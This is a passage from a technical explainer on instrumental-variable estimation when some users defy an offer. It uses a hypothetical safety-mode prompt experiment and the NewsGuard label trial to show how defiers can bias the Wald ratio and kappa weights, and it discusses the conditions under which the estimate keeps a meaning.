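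Suppose now that 20% of users are compliers, 5% are defiers, 10% are always-takers and 65% are never-takers. The mode lowers the monthly incident rate by 2 percentage points for compliers, from 8% to 6%, and by 10 points for defiers, from 20% to 10%. The rates for always-takers and never-takers are the same as before.

| Type | Users in each half | Incidents, not offered | Incidents, offered |
|---|---|---|---|
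| Always-takers | 10,000 | 1,200 (mode on) | 1,200 (mode on) |
| Compliers | 20,000 | 1,600 (mode off) | 1,200 (mode on) |
| Defiers | 5,000 | 500 (mode on) | 1,000 (mode off) |
| Never-takers | 65,000 | 2,600 (mode off) | 2,600 (mode off) |
| All users | 100,000 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

Uptake is 30% in the offered half and 15% in the other half, so the first stage is 15 points. The incident rate is 6.0% with the offer and 5.9% without it, so the ITT is +0.1 points and the Wald ratio is about +0.67 points. The mode reduces incidents in both groups, but the estimate is positive, as if the mode caused them.

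The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +2.1 points, which excludes the true effects on both compliers and defiers. With a million users in each half, the interval would run from about +0.2 to +1.1, so the company would be confident that a useful mode was harmful.

The ITT still correctly measures the effect of the prompt. Prompting 100,000 users prevents 400 incidents among compliers but causes 500 among defiers, who would have had the mode on without the prompt. The company should therefore stop sending this prompt but keep the mode, which reduces incidents in both groups.

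The company could not tell from its data on offers, uptake and incidents that some users were defiers, because a population with no defiers could produce the same counts. That population would have 15% compliers, 15% always-takers and 70% never-takers, and the mode would raise the compliers' incident rate from 4.0% to 4.7%.

Defiers can also make a setting look better than it is. In the next table, the shares and the complier effect of −2 points stay the same, and only the effect on defiers changes.

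| Effect on defiers (points) | Wald ratio (points) |
|---|---|
| −10 | +0.67 |
| −8 | 0 |
| −5 | −1 |
| −2 | −2 |
| 0 | −2.67 |
| +5 | −4.33 |

If the mode has no effect on defiers, the estimate overstates the benefit to compliers by a third. If the mode harms them, the estimate overstates that benefit even more, so harm to defiers makes the mode look more effective.

### How the sign reverses

Even when the setting helps both compliers and defiers, the Wald ratio can have the wrong sign. This happens if the number of defiers times their average benefit is greater than the number of compliers times theirs. In the safer-mode example, there are four times as many compliers as defiers, but defiers benefit five times as much on average, so the ratio has the wrong sign.

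Słoczyński and colleagues give a similar example in the November 2026 version of their guide to instrumental variables. It has two equal-sized groups of people, and half of each group gets the offer. In the first group, 20% are compliers, there are no defiers, and the treatment raises the compliers' outcome by 1. In the second, 10% are defiers, there are no compliers, and the treatment raises the defiers' outcome by 4. The average effect on everyone who responds to the offer is 2. Across the two groups together, 10% are compliers and 5% are defiers, so the Wald ratio is

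(10 × 1 − 5 × 4) / (10 − 5) = −2

In this example, an analyst who knew which group each user was in could avoid the error by computing a Wald ratio for each group, which would give 1 and 4. Splitting the sample would not help if compliers and defiers had the same recorded traits.

*Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) gives another invented case, in which the effect is 4.93 for compliers and 1.23 for defiers but the Wald ratio is −1.69. The formula gives this ratio only if defiers outnumber compliers by more than two to one. The offer would then lower uptake overall, which an analyst would notice. De Chaisemartin explains that the usual response is to swap the two labels so that "compliers" always means the larger group. After the swap, the smaller group has the larger effect, as in the other two examples.

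The problem may also affect estimates from real data. Imbens and Angrist warned that when two officials screen applicants, the one who accepts more people overall may still reject some whom the other would accept. Bail judges are in a similar position. Słoczyński and colleagues used assignment to the most lenient judge as an instrument for pretrial detention, and the standard method gave an estimate that detention lengthens incarceration by about 666 days. A method that allows for defiers, as long as no compliers share their recorded traits, gave estimates of 51 to 56 days, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Defiers may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also weight groups of defendants differently.

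### When defiers do no harm

If the setting has the same average effect on compliers and defiers, the second term of the formula with λ is zero and the Wald ratio equals the complier effect, even if effects vary within each group. For example, if the safer mode lowered both groups' incident rates by 2 points, the ITT would be −0.3 points, and dividing by 0.15 would give the correct effect of −2 points.

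Monotonicity is hard to defend for a safety setting. Defiers would turn the mode on without an offer, possibly because they are at high risk, in which case they may gain more from it than a typical complier. De Chaisemartin shows that the ratio can still be interpreted under a weaker condition, but only as an average effect for some of the compliers.

Equal effects would not correct the experiment's other results. The first stage would still be 15 points when 20% of users are compliers, so the company would underestimate how many users turn the setting on because of the prompt. The company could also misjudge those users' traits.

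### Why kappa weights do not solve the problem

Kappa weights cancel out always-takers and never-takers, but not defiers. A defier's uptake never matches the offer, so a defier's weight is negative with or without an offer and averages

p × (−(1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × (−p/(1 − p)) = −(1 − p) − p = −1

When half of the users get the offer, every defier has a weight of exactly −1. For any trait g recorded before the offer, the kappa-weighted average is therefore

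E(κ × g) / E(κ) = [P(complier) × E(g | complier) − P(defier) × E(g | defier)] / [P(complier) − P(defier)]

This has the same form as the Wald ratio, with average traits in place of effects. The companion weights κ1 and κ0 also average −1 over defiers. In the safer-mode example, weighting by them gives compliers an estimated incident rate of 4.7% with the mode on and 4.0% with it off, while the true rates are 6% and 8%. Noack shows that defiers distort the whole estimated distribution of compliers' outcomes in this way.

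No other weights based on offer and uptake could do better. Always-takers and never-takers together cover all four combinations of offer and uptake, and so do compliers and defiers. The average weights of always-takers and never-takers must therefore add up to the same total as those of compliers and defiers. If the weights average zero for always-takers and for never-takers, that total is zero, and the average weight of defiers must be the negative of the average weight of compliers.

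### Impossible traits

Suppose that 10% of compliers and 40% of defiers are high-risk. As before, so are 40% of always-takers and 5% of never-takers.

| Offer and uptake | Types present | Users | High-risk users | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered, on | Always-takers and compliers | 30,000 | 6,000 | +1 |
| Offered, off | Never-takers and defiers | 70,000 | 5,250 | −1 |
| Not offered, on | Always-takers and defiers | 15,000 | 6,000 | −1 |
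| Not offered, off | Never-takers and compliers | 85,000 | 5,250 | +1 |
| Weighted total | | 30,000 | 0 | |

With kappa weights, the estimated share of compliers who are high-risk is 0%, because the 4,000 high-risk defiers in the two halves cancel the 4,000 high-risk compliers. A company that believed this estimate might conclude that the prompt reaches nobody who needs the mode.

If 50% of defiers are high-risk, the weighted total falls to −1,000 and the estimated share is about −3%. A share cannot be negative, so the estimate must be wrong. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the error, although it plausibly could in an experiment a twentieth of this size.

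A negative share is also evidence of defiers specifically, because a violation of the exclusion restriction can't affect complier profiles. If the offer was random and the company recorded the trait beforehand, a negative share means the offer lowered uptake among high-risk users. Here their uptake is 55% without the offer and 51% with it.

A plausible share is much weaker evidence that monotonicity holds. If 30% of defiers were high-risk, kappa would give 3.3%, which would look plausible even though the true share is 10%.

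### The largest possible share of defiers

The company can't count defiers, but its uptake figures limit how many there can be. Unoffered users with the mode on are either always-takers or defiers, and they make up 15% of the unoffered half. Offered users with the mode off are either never-takers or defiers, and they make up 70% of the offered half. Since both halves are random samples of the same population, the share of defiers cannot exceed either figure:

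P(defier) ≤ the smaller of P(D = 1 | Z = 0) and P(D = 0 | Z = 1)

In the example, the cap is 15%, three times the true share. Noack proves that data on offers, uptake and outcomes cannot lower this cap without further assumptions.

Any assumed share of defiers also fixes the shares of the other three types. The first stage is known and equals the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, so each extra percentage point of defiers means one more point of compliers and one point fewer each of always-takers and never-takers. In the example, 15% of users would be compliers if there were no defiers. At the cap, 30% would be compliers and none would be always-takers.

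Even a small share of defiers can put the sign of an effect in doubt. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, reanalyzed an experiment that pressed people to vote in a 2006 primary, in some cases by warning that their neighbors would learn whether they had voted. The Wald estimate was that voting in the primary made compliers 12.8 percentage points more likely to vote in a later election. Once the share of defiers is allowed to reach 1.06%, the data no longer guarantee a positive effect. That threshold comes from an extreme worst case, in which voting in the primary stops every defier from voting later.

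In the Wald ratio, λ can't exceed the cap on the share of defiers divided by the first stage. Suppose 1% of users turn a setting on without a prompt. If the prompt raises uptake to 21%, λ is at most 0.05, and even a 10-point difference between the effects on compliers and defiers would shift the estimate by no more than half a point. If the prompt raises uptake only to 1.5%, λ could be as high as 2, and the same difference could shift the estimate by 20 points. Under one-sided noncompliance, the cap is zero.

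## View one: a well-designed offer gives a trustworthy complier effect

A company can rule out defiers by locking the setting for users who don't get the offer. Economists who defend the complier effect rely partly on this kind of control over the design. They also point out that the method's assumptions are explicit, so anyone who distrusts an estimate can say which assumption fails and for whom.

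### Assumptions about people

Most textbooks introduce instrumental variables with a linear equation and assume that the instrument is unrelated to the equation's error term. As Imbens explains in *Instrumental Variables* (2014), this one condition combines random assignment with the exclusion restriction. The linear model doesn't need monotonicity because it assumes the effect is the same for everyone. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996), Angrist, Imbens and Rubin separated the assumptions, stated them in terms of potential outcomes and examined how the estimate changes when one of them fails.

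Imbens illustrates the approach with an experiment that sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. The exclusion restriction fails if the letter also led doctors to tell patients to avoid infection in other ways, which is easy to imagine. Monotonicity fails if some patient missed the vaccine because the doctor got the letter, but that is hard to imagine. A doctor could judge both possibilities without knowing any statistics.

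The estimate was imprecise. Among 2,861 patients, 18.9% were vaccinated without the letter and 30.8% with it, while the flu-related hospitalization rate was 9.3% without it and 7.8% with it. The complier effect is therefore about −12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9 points, which is probably too small because Imbens could not group patients by doctor. The kappa weights give an impossible hospitalization rate of about −0.5% for vaccinated compliers, although chance could easily explain an error of that size.

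Defenders also accept that the result covers only compliers. Angrist (2003), in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, pointed out that extending it to anyone else requires assuming that effects are similar in some respect. Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, replied to the economists Angus Deaton, James Heckman and Sergio Urzua, who doubted that the complier effect answers a useful question. He preferred a credible estimate for part of the population to one for everyone that has little credibility.

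For an ordinary prompt, monotonicity is the assumption most open to doubt. The statistician David Freedman asked, "just why are there no defiers?" Imbens answers that an offer works as an incentive, and people seldom respond perversely to incentives. In a study that randomly assigned people to a smoking-cessation program, for instance, a defier would be someone who smoked more because of the program.

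Imbens counts information as an incentive too, but here the argument fits safety prompts less well. An honest prompt for Lockdown Mode would mention that the mode blocks live browsing and file downloads, and that most people don't need it. A user who had planned to turn it on might read this and sensibly decide against it. Whether a prompt creates defiers thus depends on the information in it and what users already believed, so the company has to guess whether there are any unless it uses a lock.

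### What a lock guarantees

Economists knew about this solution before the theorem on complier effects. Imbens and Angrist noted in 1994 that earlier work had shown how to estimate the effect on treated people when some value of the instrument reduces uptake to zero. They wanted a result for cases where no such value exists. There, they considered monotonicity "fundamentally untestable" and expected researchers to argue for it in each application.

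A lock makes noncompliance one-sided. Since D0 is 0 for everyone, the formula for the ITT becomes

ITT = E(D1 × (Y1 − Y0)) = P(D1 = 1) × E(Y1 − Y0 | D1 = 1)

The first stage is P(D1 = 1), the share of offered users who turn the setting on. Everyone who has it on during the experiment is an offered complier, and because the offer is random, these users are a fair sample of all compliers. Hence

Wald ratio = E(Y1 − Y0 | D1 = 1) = E(Y1 − Y0 | D = 1)

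This is the average effect on the users who have the setting on. Donald, Hsu and Lieli (2013) used this equality in *Testing the Unconfoundedness Assumption via Inverse Probability Weighted Estimators of (L)ATT* to derive the test of recorded traits described earlier. EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, points out that the exclusion restriction is still necessary.

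A lock also ensures that every offered user with the setting on is a complier, so the company can average these users' traits directly and doesn't need kappa weights.

Suppose the company locks the mode for the unoffered half in the version of the safer-mode example where defiers gave the Wald ratio the wrong sign. Offered users respond as they did to the prompt, and 20% of the always-takers would have an incident each month without the mode. The table groups users by how they would behave if the mode were in everyone's menu.

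| Type if the mode is in the menu | Users in each half | Incidents, locked out | Incidents, offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10,000 | 2,000 (mode off) | 1,200 (mode on) |
| Compliers | 20,000 | 1,600 (mode off) | 1,200 (mode on) |
| Defiers | 5,000 | 1,000 (mode off) | 1,000 (mode off) |
| Never-takers | 65,000 | 2,600 (mode off) | 2,600 (mode off) |
| All users | 100,000 | 7,200 | 6,000 |

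Uptake is 30% with the offer and zero without it, and the ITT is −1.2 points. The Wald ratio is −4 points, which is the true average effect on the 30,000 users who turn the mode on. The estimate from the same users was +0.67 points when the mode was in the menu.

The lock works by changing users' types. The former always-takers become compliers, so the estimate now includes their large benefit. The former defiers become never-takers, because the offer still puts them off and they would not have had the mode without it. The company therefore gets the right effect of the mode but learns nothing about the harm its prompt would do once everyone has access. The ITT of −1.2 points is the effect of an invitation compared with no access, so it does not predict the effect of prompting users who already have the mode in their menus, which is +0.1 in this example.

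### Three kinds of offer

A company can randomize access to a locked setting, a prompt to use a setting already in the menu, or the default. If it randomizes the default, the setting starts on for half of users and off for the other half. Users can normally change it, but the company can also prevent those who start with it on from turning it off.

| Offer | Types that can exist | Whose average effect it estimates |
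|---|---|---|
| Access to a locked setting | Compliers and never-takers | Users who turn it on when invited |
| Prompt for a setting in the menu | All four | Users persuaded by the prompt, if there are no defiers |
| Default on, with an opt-out | All four | Users who keep whichever default they get, if there are no defiers |
| Default on, with no opt-out | Compliers and always-takers | Users who would otherwise leave it off |

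Changing the default usually produces many more compliers than a prompt does, because users who never open the settings menu don't have to do anything. It can still create defiers. Someone who would have looked for the safer mode and turned it on may, if it is already on, first notice it when it blocks a download and then turn it off for good. A prompt and a default can also give different estimates for the same setting and both be correct, since users who respond to a message may benefit more or less than users who ignore their settings.

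Switching the setting on with no opt-out is the opposite of a lock. D1 is 1 for everyone, which excludes defiers and never-takers, so the compliers are all the users who would otherwise have left the setting off. This suits a setting that barely inconveniences users, but many people would object to losing file downloads for an experiment.

A lock can also fail to keep people out, since a user without access may open a second account or work on a colleague's computer. In a study of the Job Training Partnership Act, a US program that randomly offered training, 62% of people with an offer and 1.1% of people without one were trained. *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects* (Zhu, 2021) shows that when so few people get the treatment without an offer, an analyst can check whether defiers could have reversed the sign of the estimate.

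A simple version of the check works for any outcome coded 0 or 1. No group's average effect can then exceed 1 in size, so defiers can shift the ITT by at most their share of the population, which can't exceed uptake without the offer. If the ITT is larger in size than that uptake, it must have the same sign as the complier effect. If uptake without the offer is 1.1%, an ITT of 2 points would pass, ignoring sampling error. With the safer mode in the menu, uptake without the offer is 15% and the ITT is 0.1 points, so the check gives no assurance.

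Imbens argues that a small share of defiers relative to compliers does little harm to the interpretation of the estimate. Zhu shows that how small the share must be also depends on the size of the effect. Suppose many people get the treatment without an offer, and the Wald ratio is small compared with the share of defiers that an analyst wants to allow for. In large samples, any 95% confidence set that remains valid with that share of defiers will then include both positive and negative effects at least 90% of the time, even if there are no defiers. So if a prompt has a modest effect, anyone defending the complier effect has to argue that defiers are almost absent.

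### The NewsGuard trial

NewsGuard is a browser extension that puts colored shields beside news sources in search results and social media feeds. The shield is green if NewsGuard's journalists rate the source as reliable and red if they rate it as unreliable. In May and June 2020, Aslett, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of American adults an incentive to install the extension (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). They surveyed 3,862 people at the start and 3,337 of them again about three weeks later. They also had records of the websites that 968 of the respondents visited.

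The control group was free to install NewsGuard, so the offer was a prompt to use a feature that was already available. A script in the survey checked whether the extension was installed and active. In the treatment group, 95% of respondents passed the first check, and 80% passed both that check and another in the final week. In the control group, about 1% already had the extension. Defiers therefore made up at most about 1% of respondents, although the design did not rule them out.

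On average, the labels had no detectable effect on the quality of people's news reading. Aslett and colleagues measured quality in five ways, including the average reliability score of the sites people visited and the share of visits that went to unreliable sites. All five effects were below 0.08 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. The labels also didn't measurably change trust in the media, political cynicism, hostility toward the other party, or belief in four true and six false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

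One likely reason is that most respondents already read little unreliable news. More than 65% visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and the average reliability score of the news they read was 87.6 out of 100. Many also spent little time on pages where the shields appear, with a median of only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that choosing their sample to maximize compliance left them with fewer heavy readers of unreliable news.

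The average reliability score did rise among the tenth of respondents whose news was least reliable at the start, by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free labels ended. The larger later gain could mean that people had learned which sources to trust. But the analysis was not preregistered, and a tenth of 968 is only about 97 people, split between treatment and control. The result is weak evidence that the labels help heavy readers of unreliable news, though it is a good reason to run a trial with them.

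Aslett and colleagues lead with the ITT and put their complier estimates in a supplement, because compliance was high and so the two can't differ much. If uptake means passing the first check, the first stage is about 94 percentage points and the complier effect is only 6% larger than the ITT. If it means passing both checks, the first stage is about 79 points and the complier effect is 27% larger. The second definition violates the exclusion restriction, because people who removed the extension partway through count as untreated even though they saw the labels for a while.

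The compliance figures are not entirely consistent, since the article also says that 57% of the treatment respondents who completed the second survey had installed the extension. Even with that figure, an ITT of 0.08 standard deviations would imply a complier effect of only about 0.14. Defiers would bias the Wald ratio by less than 0.02, even if the labels' effects on compliers and defiers differed by a full standard deviation.

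The trial supports the view that a well-designed offer can give a trustworthy complier effect without a lock. But its conditions were favorable, because it used a paid incentive and almost nobody in the control group had the feature. A company whose safety setting is already popular can't count on such low uptake in its control group.

### The cost of withholding a safety setting

Locking the mode for users without the offer protects the estimate but harms those who would have used it. In the safer-mode example, 100,000 users without the offer have 5,900 incidents a month if the mode is in their menu and 7,200 if it is locked. The 1,300 additional incidents all happen to people who would have turned the mode on themselves, 800 of them to always-takers and 500 to defiers.

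In a 2009 paper, Imbens argues that a researcher who controls assignment has "little to gain, and much to lose" by letting people choose their own treatment. But he accepts that some experiments raise ethical concerns and are not feasible, and that such concerns can justify an observational study.

Defenders can reply that nobody knows before the experiment whether the setting helps. Users might take more risks because they feel safer, or move their riskiest work to a product without the restrictions. This reply is strongest for settings whose benefit depends on how users behave, such as break reminders. It is weaker for a setting that blocks a known route of attack, because the company already has good reason to expect some protection.

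A company can also lock fewer people out of the safer mode. If it locks out 10,000 of its 200,000 users rather than half of them, the lock causes about 130 additional incidents a month instead of 1,300. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of −4 points widens from about [−4.7, −3.3] to about [−5.7, −2.3], which is still precise enough to show that the mode works.

The most practical reply is a staged rollout. Companies often release features gradually to limit the damage from bugs or the load on support staff. If the company randomizes the order without slowing the release, some users get the feature later and others get it sooner, but the total wait is unchanged. Oregon's Medicaid lottery had a similar justification, since the state could not cover everyone who was eligible.

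A staged rollout can only measure what happens before the last group gets access. Measuring a month of incidents requires a gap of at least a month between the first and last groups. Measuring rare but serious attacks might require a year, and by then the company would be withholding the setting for the sake of the experiment. The company could give high-risk users access immediately, but then the estimate would leave out the people the company built the setting for.

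Once everyone has access to a setting, locking it means taking it away. Companies sometimes restrict a feature that was free. On July 1, 2020, NewsGuard began charging $2.99 a month, and the shields of respondents who didn't pay stopped showing whether a source was reliable. This happened to everyone at once, so it created no random comparison between people with and without access. Removing a security feature from a random half of its users would be much harder for a company to defend. If the company let existing users keep the feature and locked out only the rest, the experiment would exclude the always-takers, who might benefit most.

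The company can still randomize access to the existing mode for new accounts, or access to a new protection that it adds to the mode. Results from new accounts may not apply to long-standing users, and randomizing a new protection measures only what it adds to the old ones. For the existing mode and its existing users, the company can randomize only prompts and defaults, and has to argue that monotonicity holds.

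## View two: the estimate keeps a meaning when some users defy the offer

A company that can only prompt its users can rarely prove that the prompt puts nobody off using the setting. Some economists think it doesn't have to. They accept that there may be defiers and look for weaker conditions under which the Wald ratio is still the average effect of the setting on some group of users.

### Matching defiers with compliers

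Compliers and defiers enter the ITT with opposite signs. De Chaisemartin uses this to let them cancel. Suppose that some of the compliers, whom we can call the matched compliers, are as numerous as the defiers and have the same average effect:

P(matched) = P(defier) and E(Y1 − Y0 | matched) = E(Y1 − Y0 | defier)

This is the compliers-defiers condition. Splitting the compliers into matched and remaining ones, the ITT becomes

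ITT = P(remaining) × E(Y1 − Y0 | remaining) + P(matched) × E(Y1 − Y0 | matched) − P(defier) × E(Y1 − Y0 | defier)

The last two terms cancel. The first stage is the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, which equals the share of remaining compliers. Hence

Wald ratio = E(Y1 − Y0 | remaining)

The condition covers the two cases in which the Wald ratio was already known to be sound. If there are no defiers, nobody needs to be matched. If compliers and defiers have the same average effect, a random draw of compliers can be the match.

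De Chaisemartin also proves the converse. If the Wald ratio is the average effect on some group of compliers as large as the first stage, the other compliers must match the defiers in number and average effect. The condition is therefore equivalent to the claim it supports, and it helps an analyst only if it follows from another condition that is easier to judge.

In the safer-mode example with defiers, the mode lowers the incident rate by 2 points for compliers (20% of users) and by 10 points for defiers (5% of users), yet the Wald ratio is +0.67 points. The condition holds if a quarter of the compliers, or 5% of all users, gain 10 points on average. Because compliers as a whole gain only 2 points, the other three quarters must then lose 0.67 points each on average:

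(5 × 10 − 15 × 0.67) / 20 = 2

The estimate is then correct for 15% of users, but it is a poor basis for judging the mode. Among all the users whose uptake depends on the prompt, the mode lowers the incident rate by an average of 3.6 points. A company that withdrew the mode because of the estimate would be basing its decision on the compliers whom the mode serves worst.

Such a match may not exist. Of the 20,000 compliers in each half, 1,600 would have an incident with the mode off and 1,200 with it on, which is 400 fewer. A matched group of 5,000 compliers who gain 10 points would have 500 fewer incidents, so the mode would have to cause at least 100 incidents among the remaining compliers. If the mode never causes an incident, +0.67 is not the average effect on any group of users. The company's data would be the same whether or not a match exists.

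### Conditions that are easier to judge

One sufficient condition is that compliers outnumber defiers among users with the same effect, whatever that effect is. Each defier can then be matched to a complier with the same effect. This condition is easier to picture than the original one, but an analyst still can't check it because nobody observes the effect on an individual user.

For outcomes coded 0 or 1, de Chaisemartin proves that a match exists if the average effect on defiers has the same sign as the Wald ratio, or if either is zero. The next table applies this to the safer mode, keeping the complier effect at −2 points. The last column shows how many incidents the mode would have to cause among the 20,000 compliers in each half for a match to exist.

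| Effect on defiers (points) | Wald ratio (points) | Same sign, or defiers' effect zero? | Incidents the mode must cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +0.67 | No | At least 100 |
| −5 | −1 | Yes | None |
| 0 | −2.67 | Yes | None |
| +5 | −4.33 | No | At least 250 |

The sign condition also protects the direction of the estimate. Rearranging the formula for the Wald ratio gives

Complier effect = [First stage × Wald ratio + P(defier) × defier effect] / P(complier)

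The complier effect is thus a weighted average of the Wald ratio and the defiers' effect. If those two have the same sign, the complier effect has that sign too. Its size may still be quite different from the Wald ratio, as in the second row, where the estimate is half the true effect on compliers.

To use the condition, an analyst needs an estimate that is clearly positive or negative and a reason to expect the same sign for defiers. De Chaisemartin finds both in several published studies. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used the leniency of randomly assigned examiners to study how disability insurance affects employment. Defiers could exist here, as with the screening officials described earlier. But standard economic models imply that extra income does not make people more likely to work, and the estimate was significantly negative. De Chaisemartin makes the same argument for Aizer and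 Doyle (2015), in which juvenile incarceration reduced high school completion.

His example closest to a safety prompt is an experiment by Duflo and Saez (2003), who paid people to attend a meeting about a retirement plan. The payment might have discouraged some people from attending. But the meeting itself was unlikely to make anyone less inclined to join the plan, and the estimated effect on joining was significantly positive.

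For a safety setting, this argument requires the company to assume part of what it wants to learn, since it may not know before the experiment whether the setting reduces incidents or makes users careless. Defiers are also unusual users, who would turn the setting on without an offer but decline it if offered, so results for other users are weak evidence about them. The assumption is most reasonable for a setting that blocks a known route of attack. Even then, the company learns only the direction of the complier effect, which it probably expected, and the size of the effect on a group it can't identify.

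A stricter condition limits how much the two average effects may differ:

|complier effect − defier effect| ≤ |Wald ratio| × First stage / (First stage + P(defier))

This holds exactly when the defiers' effect lies between zero and twice the Wald ratio. De Chaisemartin applies it to data from Angrist and Evans (1998), where the same-sex instrument described earlier is used to estimate the effect of a third child on mothers' employment. Defiers here are parents who want two boys, or two girls, and have a third child because they got one of each. If defiers make up 5% of the sample, the effects on compliers and defiers can differ by up to 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 10.0).

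The data alone allow up to 37.2% defiers. To defend 5%, he cites a 2012 survey in Peru that asked women about their ideal number of boys and girls. Among those whose first two children were a boy and a girl, 1.8% had at least one more child and said their ideal was two boys and no girls, or the reverse. He acknowledges that the American figure could be higher or lower. He also argues that a preference for sons or daughters has little to do with how a child affects a mother's work, so the two effects should be similar. That reasoning doesn't apply well to the safer mode, because users who look for it on their own may do so because they expect to benefit.

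For continuous outcomes, de Chaisemartin relies partly on simulations. He fixed the levels of uptake and a Wald ratio of 0.2 standard deviations, then drew 4,000 populations that could have produced them. When the offer raised uptake from 10% to 40%, 67% of the populations satisfied the compliers-defiers condition, compared with 43% when it raised uptake from 10% to 20%. This suggests that the condition is more plausible when the offer raises uptake more. But the percentages depend on how he drew the populations, so they are not the chances that the condition holds in a real experiment.

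### Who the remaining compliers are

A user's D0 and D1 determine whether the user is a complier, but not whether they are one of the remaining compliers. Swapping a matched complier with a remaining complier who has the same effect changes neither group's size nor its average effect. There are usually many ways to divide the compliers, and even a company that knew every user's D0, D1 and effect could not tell which division is right.

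De Chaisemartin shows that if the matched compliers also resemble the defiers in their average traits, the usual calculation of complier traits describes the remaining compliers instead of all compliers. In the earlier example, 10% of compliers and 40% of defiers were high-risk, and the kappa weights put the high-risk share at 0%. Under this condition, the 5,000 matched compliers would have to include 2,000 high-risk users, all of the high-risk compliers. The remaining 15,000 would include none, so 0% would be correct for them.

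When half of the defiers were high-risk, the estimated share was −3%. Matching the defiers would require 2,500 high-risk compliers, but there are only 2,000. A negative share therefore rules out this version of the condition. The condition could still fail when the share is plausible, because the same compliers must match the defiers in both traits and effects, and the company doesn't observe either for defiers separately.

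### Uptake as a probability

So far, every user has had a fixed response to the offer. In reality, the same person might turn on a setting on a quiet Monday and ignore the same prompt on a busy Tuesday. In *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, a paper from August 2026, Áureo de Paula and Elie Tamer replace D1 and D0 with probabilities. Let u1 be a user's chance of having the setting on with the offer, u0 the chance without it, and r = u1 − u0 the change. If the offer is random and affects outcomes only through uptake,

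Wald ratio = E(r × effect) / E(r)

where "effect" is the average effect on that user. Someone whose chance rises from 40% to 60% counts half as much as someone whose chance rises from 20% to 60%. The kappa weights work in the same way. Instead of picking out a separate group of compliers, they weight each user's traits by r.

Suppose 20% of users are worried about attacks. The company tests two prompts. One simply reminds users that the safer mode exists, and the other explains in detail who the mode is for and what it blocks.

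| | Worried users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 20% | 80% |
| Effect of the mode on the incident rate | −6 points | −1 point |
| Chance of uptake without a prompt | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of uptake with the reminder | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of uptake with the detailed prompt | 80% | 5% |

The reminder raises everyone's chance of uptake. The first stage is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points, and the Wald ratio is

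[0.2 × 0.30 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0.10 × (−1)] / 0.14 = −3.1 points

This is a proper average, between −6 and −1. It is larger in magnitude than the average effect on all users (−2 points) because worried users respond more strongly to the reminder and so make up 43% of the weight.

This example also has defiers. If chance decides separately what each user would do with and without the reminder, 8.4% of users would have the mode on without it and off with it. The interpretation still holds because compliers outnumber defiers among both worried and other users, and within each group only chance determines who is a complier and who is a defier. The defiers therefore cancel out compliers with the same average effect, as in the compliers-defiers condition.

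The detailed prompt persuades worried users but puts off some of the others. The first stage falls to 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points, and the Wald ratio is

[0.2 × 0.30 × (−6) − 0.8 × 0.05 × (−1)] / 0.02 = −16 points

No user gains more than 6 points on average. The ratio is now a signed contrast, which subtracts the effect on users whom the prompt discourages from the effect on users whom it encourages. If the company had recorded who was worried, the kappa weights would give worried users an impossible share of 300%. Without that record, readers might mistake −16 for an impressive result.

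De Paula and Tamer prove that this difference is general. The Wald ratio is certain to lie within the range of individual effects, whatever their pattern, only if r has the same sign for everyone whose uptake the offer changes. This requirement replaces monotonicity. It is easier to accept in that it allows an occasional perverse choice, but it still excludes users whom the offer makes less likely to take up the setting.

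Their model of choice suggests when an offer will do that. A user turns on the mode if its perceived value, which is a stable part plus a random error, is positive. A reward or reminder that adds to the stable part makes everyone more likely to turn the mode on. Clearer information shrinks the error, which pushes users further in the direction they already lean. If errors are normally distributed, halving the error could raise one user's chance from 69% to 84% and lower another's from 31% to 16%. Clear information therefore violates the requirement whenever some users lean toward the mode and others lean against it. This is a problem for a company that wants to use the same message to inform its users honestly and to measure the setting's effect.

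The model also assumes that whatever makes a given user's uptake vary is unrelated to that user's risk. The formula can fail if, for example, people turn on the mode in the month they receive a suspicious email, because attackers are targeting them that month and their risk is higher. With one choice per user, the company can't tell whether users have fixed responses or changing ones, because both versions predict the same averages, though records of repeated choices could help.

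### Earlier versions of the idea

Statisticians had proposed similar conditions under the name stochastic monotonicity. As de Chaisemartin describes it, the version by Small and Tan (2007) requires compliers to outnumber defiers among people with the same Y1 and the same Y0. His own condition is weaker because it requires this only among people with the same difference between Y1 and Y0. For example, the effect is zero both for users who would have an incident with or without the mode and for users who would have none either way. Small and Tan's condition must hold in each of these groups, while de Chaisemartin's must hold only for the two combined.

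Small and Tan conclude that the Wald ratio is a weighted average effect. De Chaisemartin objects that some of the weights exceed 1, so the result is not the average effect on any well-defined group. Under his condition, the ratio is the average effect on such a group, although nobody can identify its members. Klein (2010) allows random departures from monotonicity that are unrelated to the size of the effect. That would cover users who dismiss a prompt by accident, but not users who reject it because they think the mode would do little for them.

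A later version by Small and colleagues (2017) groups people by everything that influences both their uptake and their outcome, measured or not. According to de Paula and Tamer, this version gives the same weights as their own model, with each group weighted in proportion to how much the offer changes its chance of uptake. A company might find it plausible that the prompt encourages more users than it discourages in every such group. But the first stage shows this only for users overall, and the groups depend partly on things the company never recorded.

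### What no weighting scheme can recover

Recent theorems show that no method can separate compliers from defiers without assumptions about their effects. Navjeevan, Pinto and Santos (2023), in *Identification and Estimation in a Class of Potential Outcomes Models*, studied which features of a population are identified, meaning that the data determine a single value for them. The version published in Econometrica in July 2026, *Identification in Instrumental Variables Models*, states the main result in terms of Abadie's weights: certain causal quantities are identified if and only if a version of kappa exists for them.

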